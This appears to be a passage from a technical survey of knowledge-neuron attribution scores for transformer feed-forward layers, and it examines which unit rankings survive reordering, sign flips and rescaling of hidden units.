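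They give this formula only for a plain layer. For the gated layers of Llama-7B, it doesn't specify whether to use $g_j$ or $u_j$ as the input weights. Their main experiment avoids this problem because it looks for feed-forward units that activate value neurons in attention layers, where $k_j$ is a row of the value matrix. Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons in the shallow layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random units.

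Most value neurons have interpretable output weights. One in GPT2-large, for example, promotes the country names "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and "Ireland". Few query neurons promote anything related to the answer, so a researcher who looked only for units that promote the answer would miss most of them.

### Other baselines, answers and prompts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, kept integrated gradients but objected to the zero baseline because it ignores differences between kinds of model. In their method, AMIG (architecture-adapted multilingual integrated gradients), the baseline $h_i'$ is the unit's activation after one word of the prompt has given way to a placeholder. For models like BERT, this is the mask token, and for models that write from left to right it is the end-of-sequence token. The score is

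$$s_i = (h_i - h_i') \int_0^1 P'\big(h_i' + \alpha (h_i - h_i')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

They repeat this for each word in the prompt, add up the results, and divide by the total for the unit's layer. A prompt of eight words takes eight times as much computation as one run with a fixed baseline. Dividing by the layer's total lets a weak unit in a weak layer outrank a stronger unit in another layer. The sum they print for practical use multiplies the average slope by $h_i$ instead of $h_i - h_i'$, so it no longer estimates the change in probability when the baseline isn't zero.

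To test AMIG, they suppressed or enhanced the chosen units and divided the effect on the intended fact by the effect on an unrelated one. Adding the ratios for the two operations gave these results:

| Model and language | Dai and colleagues' method | AMIG |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, English | 3.944 | 4.035 |
| Multilingual GPT, English | 5.207 | 5.603 |
| Multilingual BERT, Chinese | 5.579 | 10.285 |
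| Multilingual GPT, Chinese | 5.439 | 7.859 |

The gains are large in Chinese but small in English. AMIG is still in use. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied it in *The Knowledge Microscope* to Gemma 2, whose smaller version has about 240,000 hidden units. *One Mind, Many Tongues* combines multilingual integrated gradients with an uncertainty estimate.

The methods so far explain one word at a time, which is a problem when the answer is a sentence. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) turns each question into a multiple-choice question, so the model only has to produce a letter. In a gated layer, its method, Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), applies integrated gradients to the linear branch $u_i \cdot x$, with a baseline of zero and 16 steps. It adds up the scores from three prompt templates and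 normalises them.

Many of the top units turned out to be the same for every question, and some simply promoted a letter such as "B" or "C". QRNCA therefore multiplies each unit's score by

$$\log \frac{\text{number of questions}}{1 + \text{number of questions that selected the unit}},$$

much as a search engine gives less weight to common words. It then keeps the top 20 units and drops any that more than 30% of the questions selected. This left 12.9 units per question on school subjects and 15.2 on questions in different languages. Finding them took 120 seconds per question on three Nvidia V100 cards.

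The team measured the effect on related questions as a multiple of the effect on unrelated ones. When they suppressed the units in Llama-2-7B, the ratio on the language questions was 36.0 for QRNCA and 1.8 for their adaptation of Dai and colleagues' method. Without the final removal of common units, QRNCA's ratio was 8.5. Much of the improvement therefore comes from this filter, since removing units that serve many questions is bound to reduce the effect on unrelated ones. The two methods differed less in the share of language answers they changed, which was 24.8% for QRNCA and 16.0% for the older method.

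They also report that the linear branch gives better units than the gate. But the two should give identical scores if the gate is measured after its nonlinear function, as in their formula, because scaling either factor of a product up from zero scales the product in the same way. The difference may come from how they implemented the gate.

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) handles long answers without multiple choice. It sums the log probabilities of all the tokens in the answer and applies integrated gradients to the total. It also uses negative scores to find units that make the model worse at a task.

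Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for units that favour true answers on any subject. They gave models a question with one true and one false answer and calculated

$$D_i = \text{Attr}_i(\text{true answer}) - \text{Attr}_i(\text{false answer}).$$

A unit that supports both answers equally scores zero. They used 20 steps and kept units that stood out on at least 40% of the questions in one half of the data. They then used the other half to test whether the average difference was above zero, which guards against units that stood out by chance.

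Suppressing the selected units lowered accuracy in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing only 37 units lowered it from 62.15% to 43.31%, while suppressing the same number of random units had no clear effect. But guessing would give 50% on these questions, so the model did worse than if it had merely lost the ability to tell true from false. In OLMo-2-7B, suppressing 655 units lowered accuracy from 50.76% to 49.38%, but the model was already close to guessing, so this result is not very informative.

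Changing the prompts can matter as much as changing the formula. Dai and colleagues used paraphrases of one fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) instead uses prompts about different attributes of the same person or thing, and looks for units that respond to that person or thing in every prompt. A unit that recognises Ireland would rank well above one that helps with only a single fact about it.

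### Scoring consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, wanted rankings for a whole domain, such as programming, and argued that averaging scores over prompts hides how much they vary. For each token, RACE measures how far a unit's contribution points in the same direction as the whole layer's output $y$:

$$e_i = h_i v_i \cdot \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

These values add up to the length of $y$, so each one is the unit's share of the layer's output. RACE estimates the unit's average $e_i$ across many tokens and ranks the unit by a cautious lower bound on that average. A unit that contributes 1 on every token ranks above one that contributes 10 on a tenth of the tokens and nothing on the rest.

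The penalty for uncertainty about the average shrinks as the number of tokens grows, so with enough data RACE ranks units almost exactly as a plain average of $e_i$ would. This fits the results of an experiment that zeroed the five highest-ranked units in each feed-forward layer of Qwen3-4B and scored how much more the damage affected programming than other subjects. The score was 2.91 for RACE and 2.79 for the plain average.

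In this test, disabling the units chosen by RACE reduced accuracy on the HumanEval+ programming problems from 83.5% to zero, with little effect on mathematics or general knowledge. On MBPP+, the set used to choose the units, accuracy fell only from 82.3% to 74.3%. This difference may mean that the model could no longer produce the format that HumanEval+ requires. Disabling the units chosen by gradient times activation did far more damage overall. Accuracy fell to 10.3% on MBPP+ and to 1.8% on a mathematics test, which suggests that these units are needed for almost everything.

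RACE has a reported overhead of 0.63 times ordinary inference, compared with 144 times for gradient times activation. These figures are for 64 input tokens and 16 generated tokens, where a gradient method probably needs a separate backward pass for each generated token. The gap would be much smaller for a one-word answer. Like raw activation, RACE doesn't use the answer, so it can rank units for "programming" but not for one particular answer.

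### Switching units off

Zero-ablation is the most direct score:

$$s_i = F(h_i) - F(0).$$

Setting each unit to zero and measuring the effect requires an extra run of the model for every unit, or 352,256 runs per prompt for Llama-7B. Most researchers therefore use this method to check a short list produced by a score that needs less compute. Some set units to their average activation instead of zero.

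Zeroing units can give results that contradict their ranking. *Darkness Visible* reports an attempt to apply Dai and colleagues' method to 20 prompts in one layer. Zeroing the top 20 units for each prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, although a high score is supposed to mean that a unit helps produce that answer.

Zero-ablation also misses units that can replace each other, like A and B in the earlier example. The 2023 study that introduced AMIG also searched for such units, looking for pairs where removing either one alone has little effect but removing both has a large one. It considered only pairs because the number of possible groups doubles with every unit added to the list.

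### Ingredients of each score

The table lists what enters each formula directly. Input weights also affect every activation, and value vectors affect every gradient, but the table omits these indirect effects.

| Score | Activation | Gradient | Value vector | Input weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | yes | no | no | no | none |
| Integrated gradients (Dai and colleagues) | yes | averaged over 20 steps | no | no | zero |
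| AMIG | yes | averaged over steps | no | no | activation with one word replaced |
| QRNCA | linear branch only | averaged over 16 steps | no | no | zero |
| Truth Neurons | yes | averaged over 20 steps, for two answers | no | no | activation on a baseline input |
| Gradient times activation | yes | at one point | no | no | zero |
| Attribution patching | difference between two prompts | at one point | no | no | activation on the second prompt |
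| RelP and ADAG | yes | at one point, in the straightened model | no | no | zero, or a second prompt in some RelP tests |
| Increase in log probability | yes | no | yes | no | stream without the layer's output |
| Query score | of the query neuron | no | of the query neuron | of the value neuron | none |
| RACE | yes | no | yes | no | none |
| Zero-ablation | yes | no | no | no | zero |

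## Which changes to a feed-forward layer's weights leave the model's outputs unchanged?

An attribution score can depend on a unit's activation, its value vector or a gradient. Anyone with a model's weights can change all of these without changing the model's outputs, by reordering the units or, in some layers, by flipping their signs or rescaling them. Whether sign flips and rescaling preserve the outputs depends on the layer's nonlinear function and on whether the layer is gated.

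A gated layer with only three hidden units makes the changes easy to follow. Suppose that on some prompt its activations are $h = (2, -1.5, 1)$, and that adding one copy of each value vector to the residual stream changes the logit of the correct answer by $r = (0.5, -1, 0.3)$. The units then contribute

$$2 \times 0.5 = 1, \qquad (-1.5) \times (-1) = 1.5, \qquad 1 \times 0.3 = 0.3,$$

which makes 2.8 in total. (In a real model, later layers would also react to these additions, so the effects would not simply add up.)

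### Reordering the units

A feed-forward layer's output is the sum of the products $h_i v_i$, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. For any reordering $\pi$,

$$\sum_i h_{\pi(i)} v_{\pi(i)} = \sum_i h_i v_i.$$

When hidden units are reordered, all of a unit's parameters must move together. In a plain layer, these are the input weights $k_i$, the constant $b_i$ and the value vector $v_i$. In a gated layer, the gate weights $g_i$ and the linear weights $u_i$ must both move with $v_i$, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) points out. If only the input weights moved, each activation would multiply another unit's value vector.

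The argument works for every feed-forward layer that applies the same function $\sigma$ to all its units. The units in each of BERT-base's 12 layers can be reordered separately, so the whole model has $(3{,}072!)^{12}$ equivalent versions, a number with more than 112,000 digits. Sweeney reordered the hidden units of BERT and found that the feed-forward output changed by about 0.00003. A change of this size is expected because computers round as they add, and the rounding depends on the order.

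### Flipping a unit's sign

In a gated layer, we can reverse the signs of a unit's linear weights and its value vector, and leave the gate alone:

$$\sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(-u_i \cdot x)\,(-v_i) = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\,v_i.$$

Suppose unit 2 in the example has a gate of 0.5 and a linear branch of −3, which multiply to give its activation of −1.5. After the flip, the linear branch is 3 and the activation is 1.5. Adding the new value vector once raises the logit by 1, whereas adding the old one lowered it by 1, so the unit still contributes 1.5 to the logit.

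The flip works because the minus sign never passes through $\sigma$. In a plain layer it has to. If $z = k_i \cdot x + b_i$, then reversing $k_i$, $b_i$ and $v_i$ changes the unit's contribution from $\sigma(z)\,v_i$ to $-\sigma(-z)\,v_i$. These are equal for every $z$ only if

$$\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z).$$

Negating a unit's input weights, bias and output weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged if the activation function is odd, meaning that $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$. The function tanh, which was common in older networks, is odd. ReLU is not odd. At $z = 1$, a ReLU unit contributes $v_i$ before the flip and nothing after it. GELU isn't odd either, since GELU(1) is 0.84 and GELU(−1) is −0.16. BERT uses GELU, so flipping one of its units at $z = 1$ would shrink the unit's contribution from $0.84\,v_i$ to $0.16\,v_i$.

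GELU does come close to having a sign symmetry. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) classes both GELU and Swish as the sum of an even function, which ignores the sign of its input, and a linear one. For GELU this gives the identity

$$\text{GELU}(z) = \text{GELU}(-z) + z.$$

If we reverse only the signs of a unit's input weights and constant, and keep its value vector, the layer's output is wrong by exactly $z\,v_i$. Reversing several units together in this way would leave the output unchanged if their errors added up to zero on every input. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue symmetries of this kind in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. These symmetries require exact relations between the weights of a group of units, which a trained model is unlikely to satisfy by chance.

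### Changing a unit's scale

Minus one is only one of the factors that cancel in a gated layer. For any number $c$ other than zero,

$$\sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(c\,u_i \cdot x)\,\frac{v_i}{c} = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\,v_i.$$

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the same rule for a whole layer, with a separate factor for each unit. Llama-7B therefore has 352,256 scale factors we can set freely. If we scale unit 3 by four, its activation rises from 1 to 4 and the effect of its value vector falls from 0.3 to 0.075. The unit still contributes 0.3, but it now has the largest activation in the layer.

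We can't rescale the gate weights $g_i$ this way in Llama or Qwen, because they act inside the Swish function. In a layer with a ReLU gate, we could also multiply $g_i$ by a positive number and divide $v_i$ by the same number.

In a plain ReLU layer, we can multiply $k_i$ and $b_i$ by any positive $c$ and divide $v_i$ by $c$ without changing the outputs, because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. A negative $c$ fails for the same reason as a sign flip. GELU lacks this property. For example, GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. BERT uses GELU, so its units have a fixed scale.

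| Feed-forward layer | Reorder units | Flip one unit's sign | Rescale one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, GELU (BERT) | yes | no | no |
| Plain, ReLU | yes | no | by any positive factor |
| Plain, tanh | yes | yes | no |
| Gated, Swish or GELU gate (Llama, Qwen, Gemma) | yes | yes, in the linear branch | by any non-zero factor, in the linear branch |

Applied to the three-unit layer, the changes give these results:

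| Version of the layer | Activations | Effect of one copy of each value vector | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1.5, 1 | 0.5, −1, 0.3 | 1, 1.5, 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Units 1 and 2 swapped | −1.5, 2, 1 | −1, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.5, 1, 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Unit 2 flipped | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.3 | 1, 1.5, 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Unit 3 scaled by four | 2, −1.5, 4 | 0.5, −1, 0.075 | 1, 1.5, 0.3 | 2.8 |
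| All three changes | 1.5, 2, 4 | 1, 0.5, 0.075 | 1.5, 1, 0.3 | 2.8 |

Engineers already make changes like these for practical reasons. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives the example of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Some quantisation methods first move scale from one set of weights to a neighbouring one, so that the numbers are easier to round. This rescaling leaves the model's outputs unchanged, although the rounding that follows changes them slightly. Two copies of a model can therefore have different scales because one was prepared for quantisation.

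### Why the units can't be mixed

If hidden units could be blended with each other as freely as they can be reordered, it would make little sense to credit any one of them with a fact. This does happen in a layer with no nonlinear function. Such a layer computes $V(Kx)$, where $K$ holds the input weights and $V$ the value vectors. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(V R^{-1})(R K x) = V K x,$$

so we could replace the units with arbitrary mixtures of themselves. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online notebook by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, offers the hunch that something similar holds for ordinary neural networks. Shalizi thought that this would be a good reason not to interpret single units.

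But a nonlinear function blocks such mixtures. Suppose we replace two ReLU units, whose inputs to the function are $z_1$ and $z_2$, with units that receive $z_1 - z_2$ and $z_1 + z_2$ (a 45-degree rotation, scaled to keep the coefficients whole). New value vectors could restore the original output only if the new activations were a fixed linear function of the old ones.

| $z_1, z_2$ | Old activations | New activations |
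|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

The old activations in the third row are the sum of those in the first two. A linear function would therefore give 1, 2 in the third row, but the new activations there are 0, 2. GELU behaves almost exactly like ReLU when its inputs are large, so scaling up this example rules out the rotation in BERT too.

In a gated layer, a unit's activation is zero wherever its linear branch $u_i \cdot x$ is zero, and the inputs where this happens form a flat surface. A mixture of two units generally isn't zero across a whole flat surface, so no single gated unit can reproduce it.

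Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes can pass through a nonlinear function in this way. For ReLU, the only ones are reorderings combined with positive scalings. They also transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze that layer and everything before it, and retrained the rest. The classifier lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation, because the later layers can undo the first kind of change but not the second.

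In another experiment, they counted how many units in an image model matched concepts that people recognise. Rotating the units lowered the count when the layer ended in a ReLU, but not in two models without a nonlinear function at that point. This suggests that the nonlinear function makes individual units easier to interpret than mixtures of them.

Hidden units are therefore real parts of a feed-forward layer, even though their order and, in some layers, their signs and scales are conventions. The coordinates inside an attention head aren't real parts in this sense because, according to Zhao and colleagues, any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the head's value and output matrices without changing the model's outputs. The "value neurons" that Yu and Ananiadou looked for in attention layers are rows of this value matrix, so they are much less well defined than feed-forward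 units.

### Relabelling the residual stream

The coordinates of the residual stream have symmetries too. If we reorder them and adjust every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, the model's outputs stay the same. In models such as Llama and Qwen, we can also flip the sign of each coordinate separately, but in BERT we can only flip all of them at once, because its normalisation step subtracts their average.

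Most of Sweeney's paper is about this second set of symmetries. He relabelled the streams of seven models at random, and no logit changed by more than about 0.0001. When he flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which has the same kind of normalisation as BERT, logits changed by up to 105.8.

Relabelling the stream has no effect on hidden activations. Suppose that a stream with two coordinates is $x = (3, -1)$ and a unit's input weights are $k = (2, 5)$. Their product is $6 - 5 = 1$. If we swap the coordinates and flip the new first one, we get $x = (1, 3)$ and $k = (-5, 2)$, and the product is $-5 + 6 = 1$. In general, if a matrix $G$ reorders and flips the coordinates, then $GG^\top = I$ and

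$$(xG)(kG)^\top = x\,G G^\top k^\top = x k^\top.$$

Both branches of a gated unit keep their values for the same reason. Only the value vector changes, because its entries now refer to the relabelled coordinates.

The proof also covers rotations of the residual stream. Compression methods such as QuaRot apply these after moving the normalisation weights into neighbouring matrices. The rotation mixes the stream's coordinates, but unit 2141 still has the same activation on every input. The ambiguity in the name "unit 2141" comes from the feed-forward layer's own symmetries, which have to be dealt with separately from rotations of the stream.

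### Are these the only symmetries?

Proving that no other change leaves a model's outputs the same is much harder than checking that a particular change does. Robert Hecht-Nielsen studied the reordering of hidden units in 1990. In 1993, he and two colleagues showed that in tanh networks with any number of layers, reorderings and sign flips generate all the symmetries that apply smoothly to every setting of the weights. Particular settings can have additional symmetries.

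Héctor Sussmann had dealt with particular networks in 1992. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, presents his result for a network with one input and one output:

$$f(x) = d + \sum_i a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

Sussmann called such a network reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A unit has an output weight $a_i$ of zero, so it does nothing.
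- A unit has an input weight $b_i$ of zero, so it only adds a constant.
- Two units have the same $b$ and the same $c$.
- Two units have opposite values of both $b$ and $c$.

In each case, a network with fewer units can compute the same function. Sussmann proved that if none of the conditions applies, no smaller network can. He also proved that two irreducible networks compute the same function only if reorderings and sign flips turn one into the other. An irreducible network with $n$ hidden units thus has exactly $2^n\, n!$ versions, or 48 when $n = 3$.

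Charles Fefferman later extended the result to tanh networks with several layers, but needed further assumptions. Two of them are that every possible connection is present and that every bias is non-zero. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) objects that practical networks often violate these two.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings where reordering and positive scaling are the only symmetries. The number of independent ways to change the network's function is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, since each hidden unit has one free scale. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and biases, but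 only 10 independent ways to change its function.

However, Grillo and Montúfar also found regions where no unit can be removed but the weights can still vary in other ways without changing the function. So even a deep ReLU network with no redundant units may have weights that aren't unique up to order and scale.

The theorems in Zhao and colleagues' survey cover tanh, ReLU and a few other kinds of network, but not gated layers like those in Llama and Qwen. The symmetries derived above hold for these two models, but the theorems don't rule out other symmetries.

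It is also unclear how often trained models meet the condition about redundant units. Randomly chosen weights almost never give a network exact redundancies. But Farrugia-Roberts points out that training doesn't choose weights at random, and may favour solutions that need fewer units than the network has.

### Splitting one unit into two

The simplest kind of redundancy is a duplicate. We can replace any unit with two clones that have the same input weights and divide its value vector between them. Both clones have the original activation $h_i$, and if their value vectors $v'$ and $v''$ add up to $v_i$, then

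$$h_i v' + h_i v'' = h_i (v' + v'') = h_i v_i.$$

This works in both plain and gated layers, whatever the nonlinear function. If we split unit 2 of the example in half, each clone has an activation of −1.5 and contributes 0.75. The layer now has four units, with contributions of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.3, which still add up to 2.8.

The shares don't have to be equal, or even positive. One clone could take three times the value vector and the other minus two times, so they would contribute 4.5 and −3, which again add up to 1.5. Theiss and colleagues define such groups for any number of clones. They also describe groups of identical units whose value vectors add up to zero. Inserting or deleting one of these groups doesn't change the layer's output.

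Cloning isn't strictly a symmetry, because it adds weights to the model instead of only changing existing ones. But a layer with an idle unit, whose value vector is zero, can gain a clone without adding weights. We first copy another unit's input weights into the idle unit, which doesn't change the model's outputs because the idle unit's value vector is still zero. Then we gradually move part of the other unit's value vector to the idle unit.

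Farrugia-Roberts used steps of this kind to show that, in a tanh network with one hidden layer and at least one redundant unit, a continuous path connects any two equivalent versions. Every network along the path computes the same function. If half of the units are redundant, the path needs at most seven straight segments. An irreducible tanh network has no such paths, because its equivalent versions are isolated points.

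## Which rankings change under these symmetries, and which do not?

Sweeney answers part of this question in a short corollary. If a method outputs the indices of the top $k$ hidden units, as knowledge-neuron methods do, its output changes when someone rewrites the feed-forward layer in an equivalent form, but not when someone relabels the residual stream. He concludes that these methods need gauge-fixing, which means choosing one standard form among the equivalent ways of writing a model.

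The corollary is right about index numbers, but it does not distinguish between scores. In BERT, reordering the units changes only their index numbers, and each unit keeps its rank under any score. In a gated layer, a change of sign or scale can also change which units rank highest, depending on the score.

### The audit of BERT

Sweeney randomly reordered BERT's hidden units, which left the layer's output unchanged apart from rounding. He then looked for two named knowledge neurons. Neither was under its old number, but he found both after translating the new numbers back into the old ones. He recommends this audit for any claim that identifies units by number. The model's behaviour should stay the same, the raw numbers should change, and the translated numbers should match the originals.

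The results were almost certain in advance. If a list contains two of a layer's 3,072 units, the probability that their old and new numbers overlap after a random reordering is at most 4 in 3,072, or about one in 770. For a list of ten, the expected overlap is 0.03 units. Sweeney's similar audit of TinyLlama's residual stream fits this arithmetic. The stream has 2,048 coordinates, so two random lists of ten should share 0.049 coordinates on average. For three directions that steer the model's behaviour, Sweeney found average overlaps of 0.05, 0 and 0.

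The audit therefore mainly tests the software. For example, it would catch a program that moved a unit's input weights without moving its value vector. We learn little about BERT from it beyond what already follows from the algebra.

### Labels and units

Reordering the hidden units doesn't change their ranking, because each unit keeps its score. The selection rule of Dai and colleagues still selects the same units, since neither the highest score on a prompt nor the count of prompts changes. In any reordered copy of BERT, they would find the same number of units per fact, most of them still in the topmost layers, and the same effect from setting those units to zero. The overlap between two facts' lists also stays the same, because both lists are renumbered in the same way.

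Reordering only renames the units, and researchers do not ordinarily shuffle BERT's units, so it is not a problem for claims about a single file. Sweeney writes that such claims are "not wrong, but they are relative to a gauge".

Unit numbers can become unreliable when they are reused in another model. If an engineer deletes an idle unit that comes before unit 2141 in layer 9, the model's outputs stay the same, but every later unit's number drops by one. An edit addressed to unit 2141 now changes the unit that was numbered 2142. The problem is worse for separately trained models. Two lists of ten units, one from each model, would share almost no numbers even if the models had units with exactly matching roles, so a lack of overlap is no evidence that the models handle a fact differently. For fine-tuned copies, the numbers remain useful only if training leaves each unit in its place, which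 is an empirical question.

### Which scores survive a change of sign or scale

Rescaling a gated unit by $c$ turns its activation $h_i$ into $c\,h_i$ and its value vector $v_i$ into $v_i/c$, and a sign flip is the case $c = -1$. To see what happens to the gradient, let $F$ be the output we want to explain and $y$ the layer's output. The unit affects $F$ only by adding $h_i v_i$ to $y$, so the chain rule gives

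$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i} = v_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}.$$

The rest of the model receives the same $y$ as before, so $\partial F/\partial y$ doesn't change. Since $v_i$ has shrunk by a factor of $c$, the gradient shrinks by the same factor. In gradient times activation, the two changes cancel:

$$(c\,h_i)\left(\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\right) = h_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}.$$

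Sweeney shows this cancellation for sign flips in the residual stream. The remaining results on scores, clones and edits come from applying the same elementary algebra to the published formulas, not from a published paper.

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also survive. At step $k$ of 20, the method sets the activation to $k/20$ of its actual value. In the rescaled version that is $\tfrac{k}{20}c\,h_i$, but the unit adds the same vector to the stream as before, so the model is in the same state and the slope is smaller by a factor of $c$. The score is

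$$\frac{c\,h_i}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{1}{c}\,P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}h_i\right) = \frac{h_i}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}h_i\right).$$

The equality holds for both the 20-step sum and the integral it approximates. It also holds if the method changes all the units in a layer at once, even when each unit has its own $c$, because each unit contributes the same fraction of $h_j v_j$ at each step in both versions.

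Zero-ablation rankings don't change under rescaling, because a unit with zero activation adds nothing, whatever its scale. Rankings by any score computed from the product $h_i v_i$ don't change either, because the product stays the same. These scores include RACE and the increase in log probability that Yu and Ananiadou recommend. RelP rankings also stay the same, since RelP's straightened gradient follows the same chain rule.

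Rescaling a hidden unit by $c$ multiplies its raw activation by $c$ and divides its gradient by $c$, so a ranking based on either one alone can change. Rankings by the absolute value of the activation or by the length of the value vector are unaffected by sign flips but can still change under rescaling.

Projecting the value vector onto the vocabulary shows which words it promotes. Rescaling the vector by a positive factor changes how strongly it promotes each word but not the order of the words, while a sign flip reverses the order. If the answer is "Dublin" and a unit's value vector ranks it first in a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the flip would rank it last, and its reciprocal rank would fall from 1 to 1/32,000.

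The query score $k_j \cdot (h_i v_i)$ doesn't depend on the scale of the query neuron $i$, but it can depend on the scale of the value neuron $j$. If $j$ is a gated unit and its linear weights $u_j$ serve as $k_j$, then rescaling $j$ multiplies the scores of all its query neurons by the same factor. This preserves their order if the factor is positive and reverses it if the factor is negative. When query scores are summed over several value neurons, even positive rescaling can change the ranking, because each value neuron's scale affects its weight in the total. ADAG describes each unit by two lists, and only the one for outputs is invariant. The other list records how much each token contributed to the activation and scales with $c$, so a sign flip can make two units with the same role look like opposites.

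### Baselines other than zero

A nonzero baseline does not make a ranking sensitive to rescaling if the baseline scales with the unit's activation. AMIG uses the unit's activation on an altered prompt, and attribution patching uses its activation on a second prompt. Both baselines scale by the same factor $c$ as the actual activation, so the difference between the activation and its baseline does too. The same is true if the baseline is the unit's average activation over many prompts.

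A single number for all units isn't safe, even if it sounds reasonable. Take the three-unit gated layer from the discussion of symmetries, with activations of 2, −1.5 and 1, whose value vectors change the answer's logit by 0.5, −1 and 0.3 per unit of activation. The average activation across the layer is 0.5. With that as the baseline, the units score

$$(2-0.5)\times 0.5 = 0.75,\qquad (-1.5-0.5)\times(-1) = 2,\qquad (1-0.5)\times 0.3 = 0.15.$$

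Unit 2 ranks first by a wide margin. Flipping its sign doesn't change what the model computes, but it makes the unit's activation 1.5 and raises the layer's average to 1.5. Unit 2's score therefore falls to zero, and unit 1 ranks first with 0.25.

The table summarises the results for a gated layer. "Kept" means that the units stay in the same order, although their numbers may change. The last column refers to rescaling by a positive factor.

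| Score | Reordering | Sign flip | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | kept | can change | can change |
| Size of the activation | kept | kept | can change |
| Gradient alone | kept | can change | can change |
| Length of the value vector | kept | kept | can change |
| Answer's logit under the value vector alone | kept | can change | can change |
| 1 / rank of the answer under the value vector alone | kept | can change | kept |
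| Size of the activation × 1 / rank of the answer | kept | can change | can change |
| Size of the activation × length of the value vector | kept | kept | kept |
| Gradient times activation, attribution patching, RelP | kept | kept | kept |
| Integrated gradients from zero | kept | kept | kept |
| Integrated gradients from the unit's activation on another prompt | kept | kept | kept |
| Integrated gradients from one non-zero number for all units | kept | can change | can change |
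| Zero-ablation | kept | kept | kept |
| Increase in log probability, RACE | kept | kept | kept |

In BERT, only the "Reordering" column applies, so every score in the table gives a well-defined ranking of the units. Experiments must therefore justify choosing integrated gradients over raw activation in BERT, for example by showing that removing the units it selects has a much larger effect. A plain ReLU layer allows positive rescaling as well as reordering, with the same algebra as a gated layer.

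### What this means for published rankings

Yu and Ananiadou compared eight scores on GPT2-large, which has plain layers, and Llama-7B, which has gated ones. All eight rankings are well defined in GPT2-large. In Llama-7B, four of them depend on signs or scales that could be changed without affecting the model. These four rank units by the length of the value vector, the size of the activation, the answer's rank, and the product of the activation's size and the answer's rank.

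That product did fairly well in their tests, but it ignores the sign of the activation. If a unit's value vector puts "Dublin" first and its activation is negative, the unit makes "Dublin" less likely but still gets a high score. A unit whose value vector lowers "Dublin" and whose activation is negative makes "Dublin" more likely, yet its score is close to zero. This may partly explain why the product trails the best score by more in Llama-7B (a relative fall in the correct answer's probability of 40% against 57%) than in GPT2-large (44% against 52%), although the two models differ in many other ways.

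Invariance doesn't make a score useful, either. The size of the activation times the length of the value vector passes every test in the table, but it did badly in the same comparison, as did the other scores that don't depend on the answer.

In a gated layer, we can produce any ranking of the active units by raw activation on any one prompt without changing the model's outputs. If a unit's activation $h_i$ isn't zero, we can change it to any non-zero number $t_i$ by setting $c = t_i/h_i$.

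The table lists the toy layer's units by their original numbers, ranked from first to last under each of four scores.

| Version of the layer | Contribution $h_i v_i$ to the logit | Raw activation | Size of activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Unit 2 flipped | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Unit 3 scaled by four | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
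| Both changes | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 3 |

Unit 2 ranks first by contribution in every version. Unit 1 ranks first by raw activation until the fourfold scaling puts unit 3 ahead of it, although unit 3 contributes least. A relative cutoff is worse, because rescaling one unit can remove another from the list. If unit 3's activation were scaled up by a factor of 20, a cutoff at 0.2 times the highest activation would be 4, and unit 1 would be dropped even though its own activation had not changed.

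In his corollary, Sweeney mentions only reorderings and sign flips in gated layers. He notes elsewhere that rescaling is also a symmetry, but sets it aside because his paper is about changes that preserve coordinates up to order and sign. This omission matters for rankings by activation, because even with a convention for order and sign, rescaling could still move unit 3 from last place to first.

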